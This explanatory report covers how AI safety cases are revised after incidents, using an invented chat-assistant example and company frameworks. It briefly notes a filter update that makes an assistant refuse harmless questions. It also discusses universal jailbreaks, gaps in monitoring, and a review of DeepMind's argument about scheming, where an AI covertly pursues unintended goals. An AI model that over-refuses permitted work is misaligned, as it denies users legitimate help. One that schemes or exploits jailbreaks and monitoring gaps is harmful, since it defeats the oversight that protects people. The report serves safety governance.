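# Revising AI Safety Arguments After Incidents and Other Evidence from the Field

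## What a safety argument is and how events in the field can undermine it

A safety argument, also called a safety case, sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry adopted the practice in 1965, in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. The offshore oil and gas industry followed after the Piper Alpha explosion, and the railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham derailment. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the adoption of safety cases as a move from rules to goals. Regulators set the goal, and operators chose how to meet it and had to argue that they had met it.

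AI companies have since begun to borrow the method. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes safety cases that justify releasing a model by showing that the risk of misuse is tolerably low. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) applies the idea earlier, during training. The company wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) continues, and it treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star".

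A safety argument rests on what its writers knew at the time. Once people use the system, an incident, a complaint or a newly published attack can show that part of the argument is wrong. Someone then has to work out which part is wrong and how much of the rest is still valid.

### What the argument contains and who reads it

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety argument into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objective defines "safe enough"; the paper's example is a chance of less than one in ten million per year that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The argument breaks the objective down into claims, which are statements that must be true for the conclusion to hold, and explains why the evidence supports them. Evidence can be test results, expert judgment or records of how staff work. *A Structured Approach to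 Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also counts data from live operation as evidence, and such data can strengthen a claim as well as weaken it.

Scope covers the conditions under which the argument holds: the version of the system, the safeguards around it, who has access, and how long the argument is valid. It also includes assumptions that the writers accept without proof. One sketch by Buhl and colleagues allows for a year of improvement from better prompting and tools, and requires a new safety case once the model has improved by more than that. The developer bears the burden of proof throughout, and a reader should treat the system as unsafe until the argument convinces them.

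The simplest safety argument for an AI model is that it lacks the ability to do serious harm. Once a model has dangerous abilities, that argument no longer holds, and the developer has to rely on safeguards such as refusal training (teaching the model to decline harmful requests) and filters on its inputs and outputs. Outsiders can attack these safeguards, so events after release are much more likely to undermine an argument that depends on them.

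A team at the developer usually writes the document, a reviewer inside or outside the company looks for faults, and senior managers or a regulator decide. In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the Chinese business journalist 卜淑情 describes the internal review that OpenAI's guidelines call for. A member of another team writes a dissenting report, the training team has to answer it, and any senior leader reviewing the case can veto the training run.

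Outside review can change the assessment of a safety argument. In a 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very low catastrophic risk from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. The evaluation organization METR read that section with access to some unpublished material, and its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Such review is often optional. The blogger thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August 2026 edition but had not.

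Governments differ in how much access they have to evidence about AI safety. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Office has had the power to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) objects that developers still decide what counts as "safe" and when to stop testing, and need not disclose these as decisions they made. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found no independent verification of safety claims and no requirement for safety evidence before release.

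### An invented example

This example and all its figures are invented. A company runs a chat assistant that holds 10 million conversations a day. The top claim of its safety argument is that the assistant is acceptably unlikely to give serious help to someone planning mass harm. Four claims support it.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safeguards block nearly all requests for such help. | A red team (people paid to get round the safeguards) sent 2,000 harmful requests before release; the safeguards blocked 1,990. | The test requests resemble those that real planners would send. |
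| 2. The company finds and closes ways round the safeguards within seven days of their first use. | In three drills, staff found and closed a planted weakness within five days. | Outsiders' methods are as easy to spot as the planted ones. |
| 3. Monitoring covers nearly all use. | An audit of one week's logs found that automated monitors had scanned 99 percent of conversations. | People with harmful plans are no more common in the unscanned 1 percent than elsewhere. |
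| 4. What gets through adds little to what is already available. | In a trial, novices with the assistant drew up plans no better than those of novices with a search engine. | The answers that get through in use resemble those the trial participants obtained. |

Suppose 100 of the 10 million daily conversations contain a genuine request for help with mass harm. If the safeguards block 99.5 percent of them, three or four get through each week. Then somebody publishes a method that defeats the safeguards completely, and all 100 people adopt it. In the seven days that claim 2 allows, 700 requests get through.

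The claims also depend on one another. Claim 2 depends on claim 3 because staff will struggle to find a new attack in conversations that nobody monitors, and the unscanned 1 percent amounts to 100,000 conversations a day. Claim 4 depends on claim 1 because the novices in the trial saw only the fragments that got past working safeguards. If an attack yields complete answers, the trial provides no evidence of how useful those answers are.

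The structure is a simplified version of the one in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025). That paper works through a hypothetical developer's argument in far more detail and allows a month for corrections, rather than the week allowed by the invented company.

### What only use can test

Claim 1 rests on 2,000 requests that a small group of specialists wrote. The users are more varied than that group in language, purpose and persistence, and some will ask in ways no specialist thought of. The worked case by Clymer and colleagues has the same weakness. It claims that its test requests represent what real users would ask, but the only evidence it lists for this is expert assessment. Comparing the test requests with real ones would check this directly. A model's abilities can also turn up late. Lee and colleagues point out that developers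 discover what a model can do after training it, and that its behavior can change with prompting or further tuning.

Testing can miss a rare fault that will occur every day once a system is heavily used. A fault that appears once in a million conversations has about a 1 percent chance of appearing at all in a test of 10,000 conversations, so testers should expect a clean result whether or not the fault exists. At 10 million conversations a day, the same fault occurs about ten times daily.

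Then there are the people who attack the safeguards on purpose. Clymer and colleagues expect safeguards to weaken after release because a much larger pool of people can try to get round them. Many of those people intend no harm, but they share what they find. The worst find is a universal jailbreak, a simple procedure that turns any question into one the model will answer as if it had no safeguards. Their model of risk shows how much damage this does to the argument. The expected harm per year is

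$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt$$

where $a$ is the number of attempts a year, $D$ the damage from a successful one, $f_T(t)$ the distribution of the time people put into an attempt, and $p(t)$ the chance of success after time $t$. Safeguards work by using up time. Someone who needs answers to $r$ requests, and could make $Q$ of them a day on an unprotected model, would need $r/Q$ days. With safeguards the same progress takes $r/Q + E(r)$ days, where $E(r)$ is the time spent on evasion.

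The developer estimates $E(r)$ with a red team before release. A published jailbreak can cut $E(r)$ to almost nothing overnight, and the risk then rises toward that of the unprotected model. In a simulation with example values, the risk took three months to cross the acceptable threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a one-month deadline for corrections was short enough. The paper calls this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and acknowledges that a month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days. The right deadline therefore depends on the type of harm, and the seven days in claim 2 would need their own justification.

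### Terms for what goes wrong

Field evidence is what people learn from a system in real use, including the developer's own internal use. It comes from incidents, misuse, complaints and monitoring data. Some of it will be a defeater, which is a reason to doubt a claim or to doubt that the evidence offered for it supports it. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small drone whose safety case includes the claim that it can fly safely in current wind conditions. The defeater is "unless unexpected wind shear or turbulence occurs at higher altitudes". Most earlier work looked for defeaters while engineers were first writing the case, but defeaters also emerge during audits and maintenance and as new field data arrive. Defeaters differ in which part of the argument they challenge.

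A defeater can arise without anyone being harmed. Suppose a security researcher gets the invented assistant to produce complete instructions for a weapon, reports it and deletes the answer. This is a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. It undermines claim 1 as much as it would if the researcher had meant to use the instructions.

The company can either patch the filter or reopen the safety argument. In a patch, engineers teach the filter to recognize the researcher's method. This stops the observed failure but leaves the safety argument unchanged, with claim 1 still resting on its old evidence. Reopening the argument means treating claim 1 as unproven again and re-examining everything that depends on it, including claim 4 and the top claim.

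Doubt about one claim can greatly reduce confidence in a whole safety argument. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a fragment of a safety case with seven components, all of which must hold. To be 95 percent sure of the whole fragment, one must be 99.3 percent sure of each component, since $0.993^7 \approx 0.95$. By the same method, 95 percent confidence in each of the assistant's four claims gives only 81 percent confidence in all four together. If a defeater lowers confidence in one of them to 50 percent, the total drops to 43 percent. These figures are only a rough guide, because the method assumes that the claims are independent and the assistant's are not.

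### Doubts about safety cases for AI

The people who write a safety case generally want the system approved. So Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, call confirmation bias a natural concern and want the search for defeaters to be a documented part of the work. The standard warning is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. The review that followed drew attention to how a safety case can decay into a paperwork exercise. Such a document may be worse than none if it gives managers false assurance. There is also no strong evidence that the method works when people apply it properly. Habli and colleagues, who favor safety cases, accept that industries have adopted them because they look sensible, without conclusive proof that they are useful.

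Safety cases for AI face further difficulties. In a post for the UK AI Security Institute, *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues admit that nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case for a frontier system. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) complain that most AI safety cases argue for safety from the absence of bad behavior in tests around release. Aircraft engineers, by contrast, argue from decisions they made throughout design. The AI safety researcher Greenblatt objects that writing safety cases harms people's reasoning and thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that in established practice the case is a way of collecting evidence, from the start of development until the system is retired.

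The best reply to the critics is that an explicit argument at least lets people see what an event contradicts. Buhl, Sett and colleagues list this as a benefit, since a reader can trace how the failure of one safeguard affects the overall conclusion. In a hypothetical example from the Security Institute post, an incident team learns of a jailbreak on social media and consults the safety case to decide whether the remaining safeguards suffice. Without a written argument, the team would have to reconstruct from memory why anyone thought the system was safe. Even a biased argument has this benefit, provided that somebody keeps the document current and its writers recorded their assumptions, including the weakest, so that the team can check them.

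The person responsible for keeping a safety argument current has to trace each event to the claims it could defeat, and write down in advance which events will force a review. That requires knowing which uses the developer can and cannot see. Complaints, misuse reports and published attacks then need careful reading, because each gives a partial and skewed picture, and rare harms need statistics that can reveal a rising rate. The developer must often act before the evidence is clear, and afterwards choose between a patch and reopening the argument. Earlier disasters and the AI incidents of 2026 show what happened when organizations received warnings and had to make such choices. The law adds duties to report and correct. Finally, someone has to check that the repair worked and share what was learned with others who run similar systems.

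## Trace an event to the claims it could defeat

An incident report usually describes the product, for example that a filter failed or a customer complained. After discussions with Rolls-Royce, Kelly and McDermid, two safety engineers at the University of York, developed a method for relating such events to the claims in a safety argument. Their paper, *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, criticizes standards for telling operators to keep their safety cases up to date but offering little advice on how. Engineers overlooked changes that seemed harmless and missed knock-on effects in long, poorly structured documents.

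The following procedure combines their method with later work on accidents and on AI.

1. Write down what happened without interpreting it. "On Tuesday a user obtained complete answers to 14 of 15 questions about a toxin" is a usable description. "A bad actor jailbroke the model" assumes a motive and a cause, and whoever reads it will look at the filter and forget the monitors.
2. Ask which claims make the event surprising. Assume that a claim is true, then judge how likely the event would be. Claim 1 of the invented chat assistant allows three or four harmful requests to get through each week, so finding one is no surprise. Finding forty would be.
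3. Mark each of those claims as contradicted, as having lost its support, or as resting on evidence now known to be bad.
4. Follow the dependencies up to the top claim, and sideways to any other claim that shares the failed assumption or evidence.
5. Record the result, with reasons, even if the event affects no claim.

### Three kinds of defeater

The labels in step 3 correspond to what safety engineers call rebutting, undercutting and undermining defeaters. Kelly and McDermid's paper contains an example of each.

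A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim. For example, operating records might show that a component fails more often than estimated in the safety case.

An undercutting defeater leaves the evidence accurate but stops it from supporting the claim. Some British trains sound a buzzer when they pass a signal at danger. If the buzzer sounds too often, drivers may learn to cancel it by reflex. Tests would still show that the buzzer works, but that would no longer be a reason to believe drivers will respond.

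An undermining defeater shows that the evidence itself is bad, for instance because engineers find a fault in the software that produced it.

The label affects what has to happen next. A contradicted claim stays false until someone changes the system or the claim. A claim that has lost its support may still be true, and fresh evidence of a different sort could show it. Where the evidence was bad, repeating the measurement properly may be enough. (Whether to patch the system or reopen the argument is a separate decision.)

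### How damage spreads through an argument

Kelly and McDermid draw the safety argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, in which arrows connect claims to the evidence and context they depend on. In the damage phase of their process, engineers recognize a challenge, locate the element it affects and trace the consequences. In the recovery phase, they choose a remedy, which can be to weaken the requirement, restrict the conditions of use or find more evidence. They then rebuild the argument from the highest damaged claim downward. Any remedy can damage another part of the argument, so they have to trace its consequences in the same way.

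An event that undermines a claim or a piece of evidence also puts in doubt the claims above it, its links to whatever supports it from below, and its fit with its stated context. An event that undermines a context has wider effects, because every claim below the point where the context enters the argument inherits that context. For example, if an aircraft is safe only within certain operating limits and pilots exceed them, all the claims that assumed those limits need review.

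The paper gives the example of a nuclear reactor's control system that must respond in under 5 seconds. Analysis of the code gave a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in testing took 2.4 seconds. Engineers then discover a flaw in the analysis tool, so the 2.7-second figure is no longer reliable and the 5-second claim it supports comes into doubt. The 5-second claim still holds for now, because the test results did not come from the tool and leave a wide margin. But the argument is weaker, since tests measure only the cases that were run. Kelly and McDermid think the best response is probably to correct the tool and repeat the analysis. If the new worst case were 2.9 seconds, the engineers would update the 2.7-second claim and leave the 5-second claim unchanged.

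These deliberately pessimistic rules identify everything the event might affect, and an engineer then decides which effects are real. Kelly and McDermid want a written justification for every decision that an element is unaffected, because a wrong decision can hide the full consequences of a change. This creates a lot of work. *Safety Case Maintenance*, a systematic review of the published methods, found that the methods flag more elements than a change affects, and that companies still do the job by hand, which is expensive and error-prone. Lee and colleagues expect AI systems that produce a constant stream of operational data to create an overload of evidence, with no common standards or adequate tools for handling it.

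### Reading an accident through the safety case

Kelly and McDermid treat an accident as one challenge among many, whereas Greenwell, Strunk and Knight (2004), in *Failure Analysis and the Safety-Case Lifecycle*, start from the accident. They reason that a safety-related failure implies a flaw somewhere in the argument, so continuing to run the system without reassessing the argument is potentially dangerous, even after engineers have fixed the immediate cause. Their method has investigators assume that the top claim was false and work downward until they find the faulty assumption or evidence. Each lesson then identifies something that no current or future version of the argument may rely on. A recommendation has less force because it offers a replacement that engineers still have to show holds for the real system.

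Greenwell and his co-authors use the example of the Minimum Safe Altitude Warning system, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) introduced in 1977. The software alerts air traffic controllers when an aircraft flies too low. It had no written safety case, so the researchers reconstructed the implied one: the system detects the aircraft, the controller notices the alert, and the controller warns the crew.

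Accidents exposed failures at several points in this chain. In 1989 an aircraft hit power lines near Kansas City, in an area that a configuration error had excluded from the system. In January 1995 a controller in Georgia missed four warnings because they appeared only on a screen he was not watching, which showed that a visual alert may not be enough. The paper's sample recommendation is to assume instead that visual and audible alerts together are enough, because at least one controller will always be in the tower. That assumption could fail too. After a crash in Maryland in October 1996, investigators found the alarm's loudspeaker covered with heavy paper, apparently because of frequent false alarms.

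Greenwell and Knight recount in *What Should Aviation Safety Incidents Teach Us?* that staff in Guam had silenced the same alarm in software by setting the system to ignore everything within 54 nautical miles of the radar. The system covered a radius of 55 miles, so it monitored only about 4 percent of its area. An FAA inspector noted this in July 1995 as an "informational" item and recommended no action. On August 6, 1997, Korean Air flight 801 flew into a hill on its approach to Guam, and 228 of the 254 people on board died. In a simulation without the exclusion zone, the alarm went off 64 seconds before impact. The investigators attributed the crash largely to pilot error, but the FAA's *KAL801 Findings* (2022) includes the deliberate inhibition of the system as a contributing factor in the official findings.

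The inspector had recorded the fact accurately but had no written claim to compare it with. If the claim "The system monitors aircraft approaching the airport" had been written down, the informational item would have contradicted it. Sideways tracing might also have helped. After the Maryland accident, the investigators asked the FAA to inspect its facilities for muted loudspeakers. A broader search would have looked for anywhere else that staff had disabled the alarm because it annoyed them. These judgments are made in hindsight. Greenwell and his colleagues reconstructed the argument after the accidents, which shows that their method can organize the lessons but not that it would have prevented the crash.

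### What research on AI adds

Developers can list some defeaters before release, so that they can match a later event to a doubt they have already written down. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) does this for the argument that a model is not capable enough to add unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. One defeater it lists is that people outside the company may find better ways to draw out the model's abilities and keep those methods secret. Suppose someone publishes software that lets the model solve hacking tasks it failed in the developer's tests. That would contradict the claim that the testers had drawn out the model's full ability. The test results would no longer be good evidence that the model lacks the ability, so the top claim would also be in doubt.

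The template also makes the developer's response part of the argument. The claim about new kinds of cyberattack depends on monitoring, a protocol for revising the safety case, and an emergency protocol for taking the model offline. Goemans and colleagues list two defeaters to this claim: harm could occur faster than staff can react, and developers have strong incentives not to shut a model down. They leave the remedies to whoever writes a full safety case and call for research on how to rank defeaters by importance.

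Barrett and colleagues proposed such a ranking in 2025. It is based on how far a defeater would reduce confidence in the top claim, whether it would break the argument's logic, how likely it is to survive investigation, and how much work it would take to resolve. Suppose either of two defeaters would cut confidence in the invented assistant from 81 to 43 percent. The first has an 80 percent chance of surviving investigation and needs ten days' work, so the expected loss is about 30 points, or 3 per day of work. The second has only a 20 percent chance but takes half a day to check, so its expected loss is about 15 points per day of work. By this measure, the team should check the second one first.

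That makes sense before release, when the aim is to use staff time well. In the field, a team also has to consider how much harm could occur while it waits. If the first defeater is a jailbreak already in circulation, the team should not put it off for even half a day.

Defeater Cards are a standard form for the record in step 5. Gohar and colleagues derived them from a survey of 46 papers. Each card lists the affected claim, the source of the doubt, the event that revealed it, the assumptions behind it, its status and the risk that remains after any remedy. In one example, a drone combines data from several sensors to detect other aircraft. Its safety case assumed that using several sensors provided redundancy. In glare or partial cloud the sensors disagreed, and the drone alternated between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it. The card traces the failure to the assumption that sensor noise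 is the same in every environment. It also records that the proposed remedy is unavailable on some aircraft.

A card also requires a reason for dismissing a defeater, so a later reviewer can challenge the decision. The format has had little testing. The paper presents two case studies but no trial with users. Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team fills in cards for trivial doubts and leaves out the serious ones.

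An outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case found serious doubts that the company had listed but not resolved. The case concerned scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, because it would need both to understand its own situation and to be as stealthy as the best humans. The review, described by Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, took about four person-months. DeepMind had identified several defeaters (reasons the argument might fail) and maintained that its case would hold in the near future, but it neither estimated the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable.

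The reviewers also used events at other companies to test the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Neither event required stealth. CrowdStrike is the better counterexample because Knight's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both events were accidents, so DeepMind could reply that its claim was about deliberate sabotage. But they still show that a single change made with privileged access can pass ordinary checks and do enormous damage, and DeepMind had offered little evidence to the contrary.

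The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the document to decide on release or had written it only as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for release decisions.

### Six events and four claims

The table below lists six events involving the invented chat assistant. "Check" means that the facts given are not enough to decide, so someone has to find out more.

| Event | Claim 1: safeguards block nearly all requests | Claim 2: company closes ways round within seven days | Claim 3: monitoring covers nearly all use | Claim 4: what gets through adds little |
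|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published jailbreak. A forum post describes a method that gets complete answers to 19 of 20 harmful requests. Staff see it the same day. | Support lost: the red team never tried this method. | Untested until the seven days are up. | No effect. | Support lost: people in the trial saw only fragments. |
| Misuse case. Police report that a customer used an unknown method for five weeks to plan an attack. | Check how many others used it; one success fits the claim. | Contradicted. | Check whether the monitors scanned his conversations. | Check whether he learned more than a search engine offers. |
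| Spike in complaints. After a filter update, three times as many users complain that the assistant refuses harmless questions. | Support lost: the red team tested the old filter. | No effect. | No effect. | Check: the trial also used the old filter. |
| Monitoring outage. The monitors stop for 36 hours. | No effect. | Support lost: the monitors were running during the drills. | Contradicted for that week. | No effect. |
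| Near miss in internal use. An employee obtains weapon instructions, deletes them and asks why there was no alert. The monitor had timed out, and the audit had counted time-outs as scans. | Check how the request got through. | Support lost: this claim depends on claim 3. | Bad evidence: the 99 percent figure is too high. | Check how complete the instructions were. |
| Incident at another developer. Attackers defeat its filter. The same supplier makes the assistant's filter and monitors. | Check by trying the attack. | Check whether the monitors also miss it. | No effect. | No effect unless the attack works here. |

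The complaints matter because they show that the filter has changed since the red team tested it, even though more refusals might suggest a safer product. The outage is more serious than its length suggests because it leaves 15 million conversations unscanned. Including the 1 percent they usually miss among the rest, the monitors miss about 22 percent of that week's use.

The other developer's incident has not affected the assistant so far. But the filter and the monitors come from one supplier, so one weakness could both let an attack through and hide it from the staff who are supposed to find it. A team that looked only at claim 1 would miss this.

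Many of the table's cells contain a question. The table shows staff where to look, but not how strong the answer must be before the company acts.

### Where tracing fails

Sometimes an event threatens the top claim without affecting any claim beneath it. Clymer and colleagues point out that the steps of a harmful plan that do not involve AI can become easier. Suppose an ingredient was very hard to make, and a supplier starts selling it by mail. The assistant's safeguards work as before, and the answers that get past them still add little to what a search engine offers. But that small amount of help may now be enough for someone to carry out the plan. The argument relied on an unstated assumption that the ingredient would remain hard to get.

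Kelly and McDermid found that many safety cases leave assumptions implicit, so tracing a change takes "detective work". The diagrams can also omit links between pieces of evidence, as when one study takes its failure rates from another. Greenwell and his colleagues propose working down from the top claim, which helps expose some of these omissions. If the top claim has failed and every claim below it still seems true, something is missing from the argument, and the team should add it before closing the record.

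No event can clearly contradict a vaguely worded claim. DeepMind's case did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to supply their own definition. It also did not specify whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers wanted a section explaining what observed behavior would invalidate the case. Defeaters can be just as vague. Gohar and colleagues found several in the literature that amounted to "Unless it doesn't work".

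One way to find such wording is to try to name an observation that would contradict each claim. A way round the safeguards that is still open on the eighth day would contradict claim 2. No one can name such an observation for the assistant's top claim until the company puts a number on "acceptably unlikely" and says what counts as "serious help".

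## Write down in advance what will trigger a review

Tracing an event shows which claims it might affect, but someone still has to decide whether to order a review. The people who decide have reasons to conclude that the event shows nothing new. Many of them approved the release, the product already has customers, and a review may cost money or embarrass a colleague. Almost any single event also has a reassuring explanation, such as that the attacker was unusually skilled or that the answer was in a textbook anyway. The explanation may well be true, but a team that judges each event separately can keep accepting such explanations for years.

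A trigger is a condition, written down in advance, that obliges someone at the company to re-examine the safety argument. The company decides what warrants a review before anyone knows how disruptive the review will be. Before release, managers at the invented chat company can agree fairly calmly that ten harmful answers in a week would be too many. If there are later eleven in a week, managers who want to skip the review would have to argue against a limit they signed. The trigger only requires a review, and the reviewers may still conclude that the claim is sound.

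### The parts of a usable trigger

A trigger for claim 1, that the safeguards block nearly all requests for help with mass harm, might read:

> If staff confirm ten or more harmful answers in a week, the head of safety decides within 48 hours whether claim 1 still holds, and records her decision and reasons in the safety argument's log. If she misses that deadline, the company reopens the claim and holds back new releases that depend on it.

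This trigger includes an observable condition (harmful answers that staff have confirmed), a threshold (ten in a week), a named decision-maker, a deadline, a default action and a record. Two people looking at the same logs should agree on whether the condition has occurred, but they might disagree on whether there has been "a significant weakening of the safeguards".

The decision-maker should be a specific person or post. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership approves or rejects recommendations from a Safety Advisory Group. But Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) assigns the review of safety cases to "the appropriate governance function", without naming it. The newsletter frontierrisk calls the framework's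 governance section "thin" in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

A deadline is of little use unless it specifies when the time starts. Anthropic allows itself 30 days to publish an analysis of an unusually risky internal model, counted from the day it determines that the model is one. A company that took three months to decide would still be on time. The invented company has a similar problem, because its 48 hours start only when staff have confirmed the tenth case. It should also limit the time for confirming a case, perhaps to one day from the first report.

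If no default action is set, delay favors carrying on as before. Anthropic's original 2023 policy had a strong default. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and no longer commits to pausing regardless of what competitors do. It argues that if one developer pauses while less careful ones continue, the world could end up less safe. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

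A developer can rewrite its own triggers, so it needs a rule for changing them. Anthropic requires its board to approve changes to its policy and publishes each new version by the date it takes effect. It would also be sensible to bar developers from applying a new threshold to past events.

The record should include times when a trigger fired and the reviewer changed nothing. Otherwise nobody can later tell whether the lack of change was a considered decision or an oversight.

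### Matching triggers to claims

Claims 2 and 3 of the invented argument set limits: staff close any way around the safeguards within seven days, and monitoring covers nearly all use. An event trigger suits such claims because one confirmed violation of the limit is enough. It also suits any harm so serious that the company could not justify waiting for a second case.

Claim 1 allows three or four harmful answers a week, so an event trigger would fire every other day without revealing anything new. It needs a rate trigger, with a threshold far enough above the expected number that chance will rarely reach it. (The calculation comes with the statistics of rare harms.)

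External triggers are for claims that depend on the world outside the company. Claim 4 compares the assistant with a search engine, and claim 1 assumes that the red team tried the sort of attack outsiders would use. A published attack or an incident at another developer can undermine either claim before any of the company's own users does harm. Many companies also build on a model they do not control, so they need a trigger for changes by its owner. Lee and colleagues point out that the owner may update the model without notice, and the safety argument then no longer describes the system in use. External triggers work only if someone is assigned to look for such events.

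For some assumptions there is no data, and the best available sign that one is wrong may be that an employee has stopped believing it. A doubt trigger fires when a staff member submits even one written concern about a particular claim. The response can be modest, such as a written answer within a week from someone outside the team responsible.

Anthropic has part of this. Staff can report suspected breaches of its policy, anonymously if they wish, and the company commits to investigating promptly, documenting its findings and updating the board every quarter. In March 2026 it also published a way to make informal inquiries about possible violations. But these channels are for breaches of the policy, not for cases where an employee thinks the company followed every step and still reached the wrong conclusion about a model. The policy invites that kind of criticism while staff are drafting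 a risk report, but it doesn't require anyone to respond to it between reports.

### What would force a reassessment under the current frameworks

The most explicit duty is in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, available in full on artificialintelligenceact.eu. According to the European Commission, the chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. Those companies can also show compliance with the AI Act in other ways, as the same site's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

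A provider that signs the Code gives the EU's AI Office a Model Report, which has to justify accepting the model's risks. The provider must update the report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the justification "has been materially undermined". The Code gives five examples of such grounds.

| Grounds for an update | How observable? |
|---|---|
| A condition that the provider listed in its report has occurred. | It depends on how precisely the provider worded the condition. |
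| The model's capabilities, tendencies or access to tools have changed materially. | The provider knows when it retrains the model or adds a tool, but has to judge what is "material". |
| The model's use, or its integration into other systems, has changed materially. | Changes are easy to see in the provider's own products and much harder to see in other companies'. |
| Serious incidents or near misses have occurred with this model or a similar one. | This is the clearest of the five, since one known event is enough. Somebody still has to judge which models are similar. |
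| New developments cast doubt on the tests or the risk assessment. | Published research is easy to find, but its relevance is a matter of opinion. |

The provider's own list of conditions could be the most useful of these. Every Model Report must include the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which its justification would no longer hold, and a provider could make them as precise as the trigger for claim 1. But the Code requires a full risk assessment whenever the justification has been materially undermined (though the provider need not repeat the parts that are still valid), so the provider has a reason to keep the conditions vague and leave itself more freedom.

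The deadline is also weak. A provider that deliberately changes a model must finish the update before the changed version goes on the market. After an incident, it has "a reasonable amount of time" to do so, whereas the Code sets deadlines of a fixed number of days for reporting serious incidents. The Code also sets no default action during the review. The provider must restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary" once it no longer judges the risks acceptable.

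Providers must also update the reports on their most capable models every six months, with some exceptions. One exception applies if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed. A published jailbreak arguably changes none of these, so the six-month rule may not require an update after one. The provider would then have to recognize the jailbreak as grounds for an update.

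Developers' frameworks are more specific about new capabilities than about events during use. For models subject to the EU's AI Act, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) adopts the Code's test, under which OpenAI will update its report "as appropriate" if the basis for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined". Its examples are further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, new uses that materially increase risk, and "a serious incident". Only the last is easy to observe, and it usually means that harm has already occurred. The examples omit near misses and incidents with similar models, both of which the Code includes. OpenAI may still consider them, since the document is a public summary of a longer framework. It lists "other incidents affecting the industry" as a factor in the yearly assessment of the framework, but a year is a long time to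 wait if an attack used elsewhere in the industry also works on OpenAI's models.

Google's safety cases "may be updated as a result of post-market monitoring", including information about incidents, but Google does not require an update or set a threshold or deadline for one. Its procedure for new versions of a model is much stricter. After each round of further training, staff check whether capabilities have materially increased, and they use "alert thresholds" to tell when a model may soon reach a dangerous level. When a model crosses an alert threshold, the company has to analyze the risk and respond. If it concludes that the risk is acceptable and the dangerous level is still distant, the response may include changing the threshold. That may be reasonable when a test has become too easy, but it also lets the people who are alerted change the threshold that triggered the alert.

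Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, a schedule that outsiders can easily check. Between reports, it commits to publishing a new analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model or uses a significantly riskier one internally. Neither trigger involves an incident, a near miss or a published attack. If a jailbreak appeared the day after a risk report, the policy would allow the company to wait up to six months before publishing a revised assessment. Anthropic could act sooner, and it deals with legal requirements in separate documents. In 2024 it described non-binding plans for a rapid response to new jailbreaks, in which staff would retrain and retest the filters, but the plans did not include checking whether the argument for relying on those safeguards still held.

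### Thresholds that are too low or too high

Suppose the invented company sets its threshold for claim 1 at four harmful answers a week, just above the expected 3.5. Chance alone would take the count to four or more in almost half of all weeks, so staff would carry out about 24 reviews a year even if nothing was wrong. They would probably start copying text from one review to the next. People stop responding to an alarm when they have learned that it usually means nothing, which is called alert fatigue. The review after a real attack would then be a formality too. The altitude alarms in Maryland and Guam failed in a similar way, after staff had muffled one and switched off most of the other.

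Reviews at fixed intervals can have the same problem. In 2024 Anthropic completed a set of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline and then extended the interval to six months. The company was relaxing a rule it had just broken, but its explanation is plausible. It said the shorter interval had pushed teams to run frequent evaluations instead of doing more thorough tests and improving their methods.

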